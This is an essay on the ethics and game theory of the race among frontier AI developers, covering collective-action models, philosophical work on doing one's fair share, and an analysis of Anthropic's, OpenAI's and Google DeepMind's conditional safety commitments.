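Perhaps the fault lies with whoever set up the race. Hussain argues that institutions can mistreat people by pitting them against each other, even if the contest is fair. In his main example, a physics department has two junior professors, and each has a 50 percent chance of getting a permanent post, depending only on her own work. The department then merges the two posts into one. Each still has a 50 percent chance, but now every paper one publishes damages the other's prospects, which gives each a powerful reason to disregard what happens to her colleague. Hussain thinks the new arrangement is defective even if the two are good enough friends to keep caring about each other.

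Scarcity alone does not produce this kind of rivalry. If two patients need the only available kidney, a hospital could hold a lottery or make them play a tennis match. Hussain points out that only the tennis match makes them compete. Likewise, the rewards for releasing a model first depend partly on rules that governments could change, such as those on liability for accidents and mandatory testing. A could reasonably complain that those rules penalise a company for being careful.

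Hussain is mainly concerned with institutions that people cannot easily leave and that control citizens' access to important goods, such as jobs, health care and education. A company can stop developing frontier models, and its engineers can usually find other work, so A's complaint is weaker than the professors'. Members of the public have a stronger claim to protection because they can't escape the effects of the race.

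He also sets a stricter limit, which applies to all human beings. An institution of this kind must not give its members strong reasons to disregard one another's survival. He imagines a Roman emperor who throws two citizens into an arena with a single exit and announces that only one may leave. The emperor wrongs both of them, and we would hardly blame either man for running to the door. But if one of them set fire to the stands to slow the other down, he could not justify this to the spectators by citing the emperor's cruelty.

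## When rivals have reason to hold back together

Even a company that felt no duty to anybody would have a reason to avoid a catastrophe, because it would lose its customers. The heads of two frontier developers have said they would welcome joint restraint. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

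If self-interest alone could lead rivals to hold back together, their collective obligation would be fairly easy to fulfil, and few of them could excuse themselves by saying they had no assurance that the others would hold back. Whether self-interest is enough depends on how much a company gains by going ahead alone and how soon the others notice.

### Profits in a single round

Version A of the three-company example has so far counted only deaths. Suppose now that each company cares only about its own profit and earns nothing if a catastrophe happens. The market is worth 90 units. If all three companies act alike, each gets 30. A lone racer gets 46 and leaves 22 for each of the two that pace. Two racers get 37 each and leave 16 for the company that paces. Multiplying these profits by the chance of survival gives each company's expected profit:

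| What its two rivals do (Version A) | Profit if the company paces | Profit if it races |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 30 × 0.99 = 29.7 | 46 × 0.93 = 42.8 |
| One paces and one races | 22 × 0.93 = 20.5 | 37 × 0.91 = 33.7 |
| Both race | 16 × 0.91 = 14.6 | 30 × 0.90 = 27.0 |

Racing pays more in every row, so all three companies race and earn 27 each, although they would each earn 29.7 if all three paced. Game theorists call this kind of collective action problem a prisoner's dilemma. The market is worth 90 in every case, so the gain of 2.7 each from pacing together comes entirely from the lower risk of catastrophe.

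Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt, in which each party would hold back if and only if the others did. It does not fit this table, because a company that knew both rivals would pace could raise its expected profit from 29.7 to 42.8 by racing.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, explains how danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes. A side that builds alone either wins a prize worth *W* or causes a disaster that harms it by *D*. Building alone is worse than joint restraint if the chance of disaster is more than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because neither side loses if both hold back.

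### When the rounds repeat

Companies compete for years, so a company that races today may find its rivals racing tomorrow. Suppose the round repeats until a catastrophe happens. Each company paces until one of them races, and then they all race in every later round. This strategy is called a grim trigger.

Let δ be the weight that a company gives to next round's profit compared with the same profit now. If all three pace, each has a 99 percent chance of reaching the next round, so the value of pacing forever is

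*P* = 29.7 + 0.99δ*P* = 29.7/(1 − 0.99δ).

In the same way, the value of racing forever is *R* = 27/(1 − 0.9δ). A company that breaks ranks earns 42.8 at once and has a 93 percent chance of reaching a next round in which everybody races. It therefore keeps pacing only if

29.7/(1 − 0.99δ) ≥ 42.8 + 0.93δ × 27/(1 − 0.9δ).

| Weight on next round's profit (δ) | Value of pacing | Value of breaking ranks |
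|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| 0.64 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| 0.90 | 272.5 | 161.7 |

Restraint therefore holds when the companies value next round's profit at least about 0.64 times as much as this round's. The threat to race is credible because, once the other two are racing, a company that paced would immediately give up 12.4 units of profit to lower the risk by one percentage point, which is worth at most 2.7 units of later profit.

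If a round lasts a year, a required weight of 0.64 is not hard to meet. An investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year gives next year's profit a weight of about 0.91. But the 0.64 figure applies only if rivals notice a breach and respond within one round. If they needed two rounds, the company in breach would collect the lone racer's profit twice, and the required weight would rise to about 0.74.

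Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, objects that this kind of restraint requires patient players who observe one another perfectly and play forever, and that AI development does not meet these conditions. The players need not play forever, though, as long as nobody knows which round will be the last. If everyone knew that round ten was the last, each company would race in it. Nobody could then punish a breach in round nine, so each would race in that round too, and so on back to round one.

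Competition in AI could realistically have a last round, because a company that built superintelligence first might dominate its rivals so completely that they could never retaliate. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, which weakens their reasons to cooperate. They thought it might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which the same companies would compete again and again.

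The same 2019 paper lists five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, large gains from cooperating, small losses from cooperating when the others do not, small gains from exploiting the others, and heavy losses if nobody cooperates. By these standards the three companies start badly. In a single round, each gains 2.7 units if all three cooperate, but 13.1 if it exploits the other two. Lowering that reward would help most. If a company racing alone could take less than about 32 units of the market instead of 46, no company would gain by being the first to stop cooperating, even in a single round.

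Askell and her co-authors also stress that companies can cooperate while still competing. Rivals could agree on how much to invest in safety and each still try to build the better product.

### A race between capability and safety

In the repeated round, companies can only race or pace, and each combination of their choices carries a fixed risk. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is below full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

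Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Pacing means advancing along the safety threshold at speed *g*.

The results are easiest to follow if the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs above the threshold, is a constant λ. When both firms pace, each gives up 1 − *g* units of progress per year. Each unit a firm gives up lowers its profit growth by α, while each unit its rival gives up raises it by β. Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β) a year and removes a hazard of λ, so the firms prefer it only when λ is greater than that reduction.

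A leading firm has less reason to slow down if its rival will race regardless. If it slows down, it loses (1 − *g*)α, with no restraint from its rival to reduce the loss, so a temporary slowdown is worthwhile only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. Below the lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), always racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint pacing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, permanent joint pacing is an equilibrium but always racing is not.

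Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 0.35 a year. The cutoffs are then 0.15 and 0.25. For a firm at the safety threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 5 times its current annual profit, and racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ), or 1/(0.05 + λ), times that profit.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
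|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.20 | 5 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.9 | Pacing only |

With a hazard of 0.20, the firms are in a stag hunt, and the model does not settle whether they will race or pace.

With a hazard of 0.10, no threat could make the firms pace forever. A firm that races from the threshold sets the frontier itself, so its rival can neither add to the danger nor push the firm's value below 6.7, which is more than the 5 it is promised for pacing. This does not rule out every lesser form of restraint. Fudenberg and Koh prove that low risk can make constant racing the only possible outcome, but their proof requires heavier discounting, at a rate of about 0.87 in this case.

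Faster safety work makes restraint more attractive because firms that keep to the threshold lose less by waiting. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.06 and 0.10, and pacing becomes the only equilibrium for firms facing a hazard of 0.20. Patience was decisive in the repeated round, but it does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. It matters if the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, because a patient firm cares more about those later dangers.

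Firms also have less reason to pause if their AI is already ahead of safety, because the danger continues during the pause while their profits stop growing. With a hazard of 0.20 and the other figures unchanged, they would jointly prefer to race if safety work needed more than about eight months to catch up. Since Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, profit may be a poor motive for the restraint he has in mind. The outlook is better in *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same two economists, which assumes that only developing new technology is dangerous, so stopping removes the danger at once.

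### What suits the companies and what is impartially best

Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace in more cases if they counted society's losses as well as their own. With a hazard of 0.10, both firms would reject restraint even if a perfectly reliable referee offered to enforce it. Yet pacing along the threshold carries no risk in this model, while racing carries about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in the first year and 63 percent within ten years. If a disaster would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths from the first year of racing is about 760 million.

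An impartial comparison would count both the people a catastrophe would kill and the people who would die waiting for benefits AI could bring. The firms' comparison counts neither group. They prefer racing until the hazard passes 0.15, a threshold that depends on how fast their profits grow, not on how many people would die.

Better coordination could make the public less safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that when profits grow quickly enough, two firms can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. This is possible, for example, with a discount rate of 0.32 and a hazard of 0.16. Outsiders therefore have reason to examine what rivals agree to, whether or not the agreement is legal.

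The same gap appears in the three-company example. Suppose each unit of profit is a billion dollars. If all three pace instead of racing, they gain $8.1 billion in a single round and avert 720 million expected deaths, or about $11 for each death averted. Almost any concern for other people would give them a stronger reason to pace than that money would.

Even slight concern for other people's lives would change the game. A company that races while both rivals pace gains $13.1 billion and causes 480 million additional expected deaths, a gain of about $27 per death. The gain per death is about $83 if one rival is already racing and about $155 if both are. Version A is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if the companies value other people's lives at less than $27 each. If they counted each death as a loss of $30, they would be in a stag hunt, and each would pace if assured that the others would.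 A company that counted each death as a loss of $200 would pace whatever its rivals did.

### When more danger does not deter

Greater danger favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it need not slow a race at all.

Two players, which Tan mostly treats as countries, compete to be the first to deploy an AI that can do any intellectual task. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both players suffer a ruinous loss *D*. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

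leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from ruin is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

If the prize is 50, the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 90 percent and the loss from ruin is 500, the leader expects 45 − 50 − 10 = −15 and the follower expects −50. A player who has to choose between these roles will lead, although leading has a negative expected value. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region, which here runs from about 11 to 67. If the loss from ruin doubles to 1,000, the region runs from about 11 to 122, so a larger loss widens the range of prizes for which players deploy against their own interests.

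The arithmetic is right, but the danger cancels out only if the follower faces the same danger as the leader. That is true if somebody will certainly deploy an equally dangerous system, but not if both players can wait, since each would then get 0 instead of −15 or −50. In Version A, the danger does not cancel out either, because a company that paces lowers the risk by one to six percentage points.

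Tan assumes that the race is already under way and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of players before the race begins. They find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan's game also ends when someone deploys, so players cannot punish a breach in a later round. Tan's conclusion therefore applies best to the last moments of a race for a decisive prize, and much less well to companies that will release many more models and can still slow down.

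The risk of catastrophe can even give a player more reason to race. If I think my system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and my rival's has only 85 percent, a catastrophic loss (*D*) of 500 units makes leading worth an extra 500 × 0.05, or 25 units, to me. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows with *D*, so the player most worried about catastrophe may race the hardest. If each player believes its own system is safer, both have this extra reason to lead, and at least one of them is wrong.

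In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related result about firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, firms race above a critical market size even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The paper also finds that splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom.

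One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With the original figures, promising the follower about 45 percent of it would keep both players from deploying until the prize was worth the ruin of both. Even this standard is not impartial, because it counts only the two players' losses.

Sharing profits also works well in the three-company example. If the companies pooled their profits and split them equally, each would get 30 units whether it raced or paced, as long as there was no catastrophe. If its two rivals paced, a company would expect 29.7 units by pacing and 27.9 by racing. Pacing would also earn it slightly more if one or both rivals raced. Because no company could win a larger share by racing, even a small expected loss from catastrophe would be enough to make selfish companies pace.

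### What rivals can see of one another

A threat to race in response to a breach is useless if nobody notices the breach, so rivals need some information about one another. But an early model of the AI race suggests that they should know less about one another, rather than as much as possible.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose once how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely that AI is to cause a disaster. Unlike the three profit-seeking companies, the teams have some degree of enmity, which measures how much they mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

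The table gives the chance of disaster for three teams when capability and precautions have equal weight, meaning that the largest possible difference in either changes a team's score by the same amount:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 33% | 53% |

Information about capabilities increases the risk because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When teams don't know even their own capabilities, they cannot tell when cutting precautions would be decisive. Less enmity between teams reduces the risk a great deal in both columns, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams.

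Their teams choose only once, so a team can learn that a rival is close but can never see the rival hold back and then hold back in return. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, and in their model the harm comes from secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh consider a fixed lag between building an AI model and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about the new system. A firm that races in secret for *L* years gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

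With the same figures as before, firms cannot sustain pacing at a hazard below 0.15, even with a short lag. They can sustain it at 0.16 if the lag is no longer than about six months, at 0.20 if it is no longer than about three years, and above 0.25 with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside them and track their unreleased models. They also show that joint racing remains an equilibrium outcome at every lag they consider, so an evaluator would make restraint possible but would not guarantee it.

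*Racing to Ruin* adds the possibility that either firm is of a kind that never stops racing. Each firm can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. If the delay tends to be too long, both firms may race until disaster because neither expects the other to respond in time. If the firms trust each other too little, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.

At middling levels of trust, getting news of a rival's decision to stop faster can do harm at first and help only once the news is fast enough. Faster news tempts both firms to keep racing until they see the other stop. In one illustration, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, and a disaster is very likely if they continue. They can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each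 would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. When news is faster still, a firm has reason to stop first, since a willing rival will soon follow. A partly improved monitoring system could therefore be worse than a slow one, at least in this simple model with two firms that can never restart.

Tan thinks verification would calm a race in its early stages, when it shows each player that the other is far from success. Near the end it might do the opposite, because a country that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

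Pausing together may help mainly because it allows a longer pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates two countries whose race at full speed has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers the chance to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and to 27 percent if both do. If the leader pauses alone for more than 12 months, its rival overtakes it, but the two can pause together for 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7 percent.

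These figures assume that the first country to succeed ends the danger from the other. If the second country still goes through its own dangerous period, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent. The countries would also need terms that deter either from advancing in secret.

What rivals learn about one another probably matters as much as how quickly they learn it. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* and the country in Tan's final sprint cut corners because they discover how close a rival is, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because they can quickly find out whether a rival has sped up. An outside evaluator could report whether each company had kept to an agreed speed without revealing how far ahead it was.

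## What one company owes when the others do not act

An outside evaluator might report that two of the three invented companies are racing and do not plan to stop. The third could then do what it would have owed if all three had cooperated, do more to make up for its rivals, or decide that it owes nothing and race too. Philosophers have mostly discussed this choice in writing about poverty, where one person's refusal to give leaves more for everyone else to do.

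### Doing one's share and no more

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to make up for other people's failures. Under his Compliance Condition, a principle of beneficence should not demand more of a person when others shirk than it would if everyone complied from now on.

Schroeder, in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, explains the appeal of this view with an example from Jonathan Cohen. Ten people on an island have plenty of food and ten have very little. Eight of the rich each feed one poor person, which leaves two people close to starvation. Cohen thinks those two should blame the two rich islanders who gave nothing, even if the other eight still have food to spare.

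The view is much less appealing in an emergency. Megan and Nick pass a shallow pond where two children are drowning. Megan saves one child and Nick walks on. If both had done their part, Megan would have saved only one, so on Murphy and Cohen's view she may leave the second child to drown. Both accept this reluctantly, because they see no way to avoid it without again making the duty to help the poor too demanding.

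Other philosophers think that people who have done their share must sometimes take up the slack, meaning do part of what the shirkers left undone. Garrett Cullity argued in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) that the unfairness of having to do more than others does not make it acceptable to let somebody die. Anja Karnein's *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) points out that the victims have not treated anybody unfairly. Megan has a complaint against Nick, but if she acts on it by leaving, the child suffers for a dispute between two adults. Zofia Stemplowska also defends a duty to take up the slack in *Doing More Than One's Fair Share* (2016).

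Suppose each of the three companies ought to put $1 billion into shared safety research, and every billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. B and C pay nothing. On Murphy's view, A owes only its own $1 billion. His critics would ask A to cover the missing $2 billion as well, unless the cost was too great. That extra money would avert 16 million expected deaths at $125 each, so A could hardly argue that the cost was too great. A could demand repayment from B and C afterwards.

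In *Excused by the Unwillingness of Others?* (2012), Robert Goodin considers tasks that one party cannot usefully begin alone. He observes that if B's unwillingness excused A and A's unwillingness excused B, both could escape their duty just by refusing it. He concludes that each must at least be willing to act if enough others will, which is close to the readiness that Aas requires. A company that says it would pause if everyone did can therefore excuse its inaction only if the statement is true.

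### What a fair share of restraint is

Taking up the slack makes sense when a group has to produce a fixed amount of something, such as food or money. But in pacing, A's share is to stop adding danger of its own, and that share is the same whether or not B and C do theirs. Murphy's condition keeps the demand on A from growing when others fail to do their share. It does not allow A to do less, just as other people's drunk driving does not permit me to drive drunk.

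Pacing demands a slightly smaller sacrifice from A when both rivals race than when both pace. On the profit figures for Version A, A gives up 12.4 units by not racing if both rivals race, and 13.1 if both pace. A could reply that pacing costs more when it paces alone, because it then expects only 14.6 units, compared with 29.7 if all three pace. But that comparison measures how much A's profit depends on its rivals' choices, not how much A gives up by pacing.

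Murphy measures demands by how well off people are overall. As a result, Schroeder notes, anyone who would be better off if everyone complied with morality has, on Murphy's view, no duty to help anybody in the actual world. Each company earns 27 units when all three race, but would earn 29.7 if all three paced. If profit stands in for well-being, A would therefore owe the public nothing, even though it could avert 80 million expected deaths by pacing.

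But Murphy's condition applies only to beneficence, which he thinks binds people as a group, while other moral principles bind each agent individually. If A's racing endangers the public, as it does in Version A, A breaches a duty of its own, and its rivals' behaviour does not relax that duty. So even on Murphy's view A must pace. His condition only spares A from having to do more, such as paying for its rivals' safety work.

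Each company's share of a collective duty is harder to work out when the companies are unequal. Schulz compares a collective duty to the claim that party guests are together entitled to the whole birthday cake, which does not tell any guest how much to take. Developers could each delay by the same number of months, bear the same financial loss, or slow down in proportion to the danger they add. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a trailing firm adds no danger until it overtakes the leader. If this model is right, equal delays would be a poor rule, and the leader should do most of the slowing.

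### When nobody has planned for defaulters

Schroeder thinks that Murphy and Cohen divide group duties too neatly. Alice, Bob and Carol play in a piano trio and agree to paint David's house in return for rehearsing there. Alice falls ill, and David comes home to find the house two-thirds painted. Bob and Carol can't satisfy him by saying that each of them did a third. Alice may have let the other two down, but the trio has let David down, and he can hold all three to their agreement.

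On Schroeder's account, a group with a duty needs a plan, and a back-up plan in case some members don't do their part. If the group has adopted reasonable plans, each member should follow them. If it has not, what a member owes depends on how many reasonable back-up plans there are. At the pond, the only workable back-up plan is for Megan to save the second child, so she must. In a famine, the group might tax everyone, reward people who give, or ask those who have already given to give more. Until it chooses, there is no fact about exactly how much extra Megan owes.

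A group cannot always form a plan by counting its members' opinions. Suppose company A favours longer testing, B favours a limit on computing power, and C favours later releases. All three agree that they need at least one of these measures, but each measure would lose a vote two to one. Schroeder uses a puzzle of this kind, known as the discursive dilemma, to argue that a group needs its own decision process, such as debate followed by votes, before it has a plan.

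In Version A, any reasonable back-up plan would have A pace, because that lowers the risk whatever the others do. So A must pace, even if nobody has settled whether it must also fund its rivals' safety work. In Version B, no reasonable plan for dealing with two determined racers would have A pace alone, since that would raise the risk. On Schroeder's account, A could race with a partly clear conscience, but it would still be party to a group's moral failure and would have to help the group organise itself.

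Schroeder assumes that groups can have duties that do not reduce to their members' duties, which Collins would dispute. He also does not argue that any group has a duty of beneficence. He thinks his account suits cases where members bear some responsibility for other people's hardship, and AI developers fit that description better than most donors do. Unfortunately, his account would also let a company keep its obligations vague by preventing any plan from forming. The duty to help organise is meant to stop this, but that duty is also rather vague.

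### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover's essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses.

An AI developer who says the same might mean that stopping would make no difference, that stopping would make things worse, or that taking part is permissible. People often assert one of the two factual claims and then treat the moral claim as proved.

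The claim that stopping makes no difference is false in Version A. If B and C race, A lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent by pacing, which means 80 million fewer expected deaths. The scientist's job is also a misleading comparison, because his laboratory has one vacancy that somebody will fill, whereas B already has its own model and will not build a second to replace A's. B might hire A's engineers or buy A's chips, but then its rate of progress would depend partly on what A did.

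Glover also shows why small contributions matter. A hundred armed bandits descend on a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they find 100 beans in each of 100 bowls, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as they were the first week. Glover concludes that we must count a harm too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable one. A company that added a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk would add 800,000 expected deaths.

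Schulz gives another reason to doubt the claim. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that individuals have no duty to cut their own greenhouse gas emissions, because one person's emissions make no difference to the climate. Schulz replies that such a duty might come from a collective duty, in which case we should judge each person's cut as a contribution to what everyone must do together. This could explain why a company should do its part even if its own effect were negligible, but it is a poor reason to do so when that would be harmful.

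In Version B, pacing alone raises the risk from 10 to 11 percent if both rivals race. Bernard Williams describes a similar predicament in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job by an older colleague researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. The colleague says that if George declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thinks this answer comes too easily, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and George cannot treat his deepest convictions as just one more preference to weigh.

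Some engineers at an AI company may be in George's position, and they could reasonably refuse to work on a dangerous model. The company has a weaker case for refusing on grounds of integrity, since only people have ground projects. The stakes in Version B are also far higher than in George's case, because pacing alone would lead to 80 million more expected deaths. Williams himself thought that Jim probably should shoot one captive to save just nineteen others.

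A company would need good evidence that it was in this position, however. Suppose A thinks that each rival has the same chance, *q*, of pacing, and that the two will decide independently. By pacing, A lowers the expected risk by

3*q*² + 6*q* − 1

percentage points. This is positive whenever *q* is above about 15 percent, so A should race only if it is about 85 percent sure of each rival.

Even if stopping would make no difference, or would make things worse, that is not enough to show that taking part is permissible. In the first case, a company might still be wrong to do the harm itself, as the Gestapo officer Franz was. In the second, only racing that lowers the risk is justified, so a company would have to slow down as soon as either rival did.

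Asking how much risk one company adds can also hide most of the danger. When all three companies race in Version A, each adds one percentage point of risk, given what the other two are doing. If each accurately reported what it added, the total would be three points, although racing together adds nine. If the companies divided the nine points equally, each would be responsible for three points, or 240 million expected deaths.

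### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic once publicly committed, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. This commitment did not depend on what its rivals did.

Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cited a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

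This argument depends on the claim that stopping would make things worse. Version B of the example assumes this, but Anthropic has to show that it holds in practice. The company acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Tests had not clearly shown whether its models had reached dangerous levels of capability. In biology, for example, the models passed most quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called RAND's highest security standard "currently not possible".

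A company that cannot protect a model from the most capable foreign spies can still decline to train it, as the old commitment would have required. So the commitment was possible to keep even if the safeguards were too difficult, though keeping it might have been very expensive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them could require a delay. These two apply to "highly capable" models, which are models that cross a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

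| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
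| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitments to delay apply when a company has a clear lead or when everyone in the industry is careful. They don't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. In other circumstances, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Under Version A, a company in such a race ought to pace, which this policy allows but does not commit it to do.

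The threshold may already matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the company's models crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. But American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

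The policy partly addresses companies that report only the risk they add. If Anthropic judges that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. But the policy sets no limit on how large a "small" contribution can be, so a company adding one percentage point in Version A could follow this procedure and still race.

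Some of the policy's defenders say the old commitment was never as firm as it looked. An insider's personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company will not follow. These are good reasons to announce a change openly, but they don't show that the company should have been unwilling to keep the commitment. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

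Critics see the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin included this loss in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including strict filtering of biological information and the delayed release of an earlier model called Mythos. Those choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But Anthropic made each of them at its own discretion, and a commitment is meant to hold even when the company would rather not act on it.

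Anthropic's main rivals had already made their standards partly conditional on other developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 was looser. It recommended its measures to the whole industry, saying they would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations took similar ones, and said that Google's own adoption might depend on what others did.

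In Version A, Google DeepMind's reasoning would be mistaken, because one company's restraint lowers the risk even if no other company joins in. OpenAI's rule gives the right answer if we extend it from safeguards to speed, since adding 80 million expected deaths is surely a meaningful increase. The rule also limits how much one careless company can weaken the others' standards, because it lets OpenAI lower its own only part of the way to a rival's. However, OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

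### The race to the top

Version B assumes that a company that holds back loses its good influence on its rivals. Amodei relies on this kind of influence when he defends Anthropic's place near the front. He calls the process a race to the top, meaning the spread of responsible practices, not a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

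Some evidence supports his view. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first scaling policy in September 2023. The timing doesn't prove they were following its example, because governments were also asking developers for safety policies that year.

Zvi objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner as well as to take more care. This does more harm than good if even the most careful company's standards are far too low, as he thinks they are. He adds that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place. Zvi also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them, which would mislead rivals about how important the practice is.

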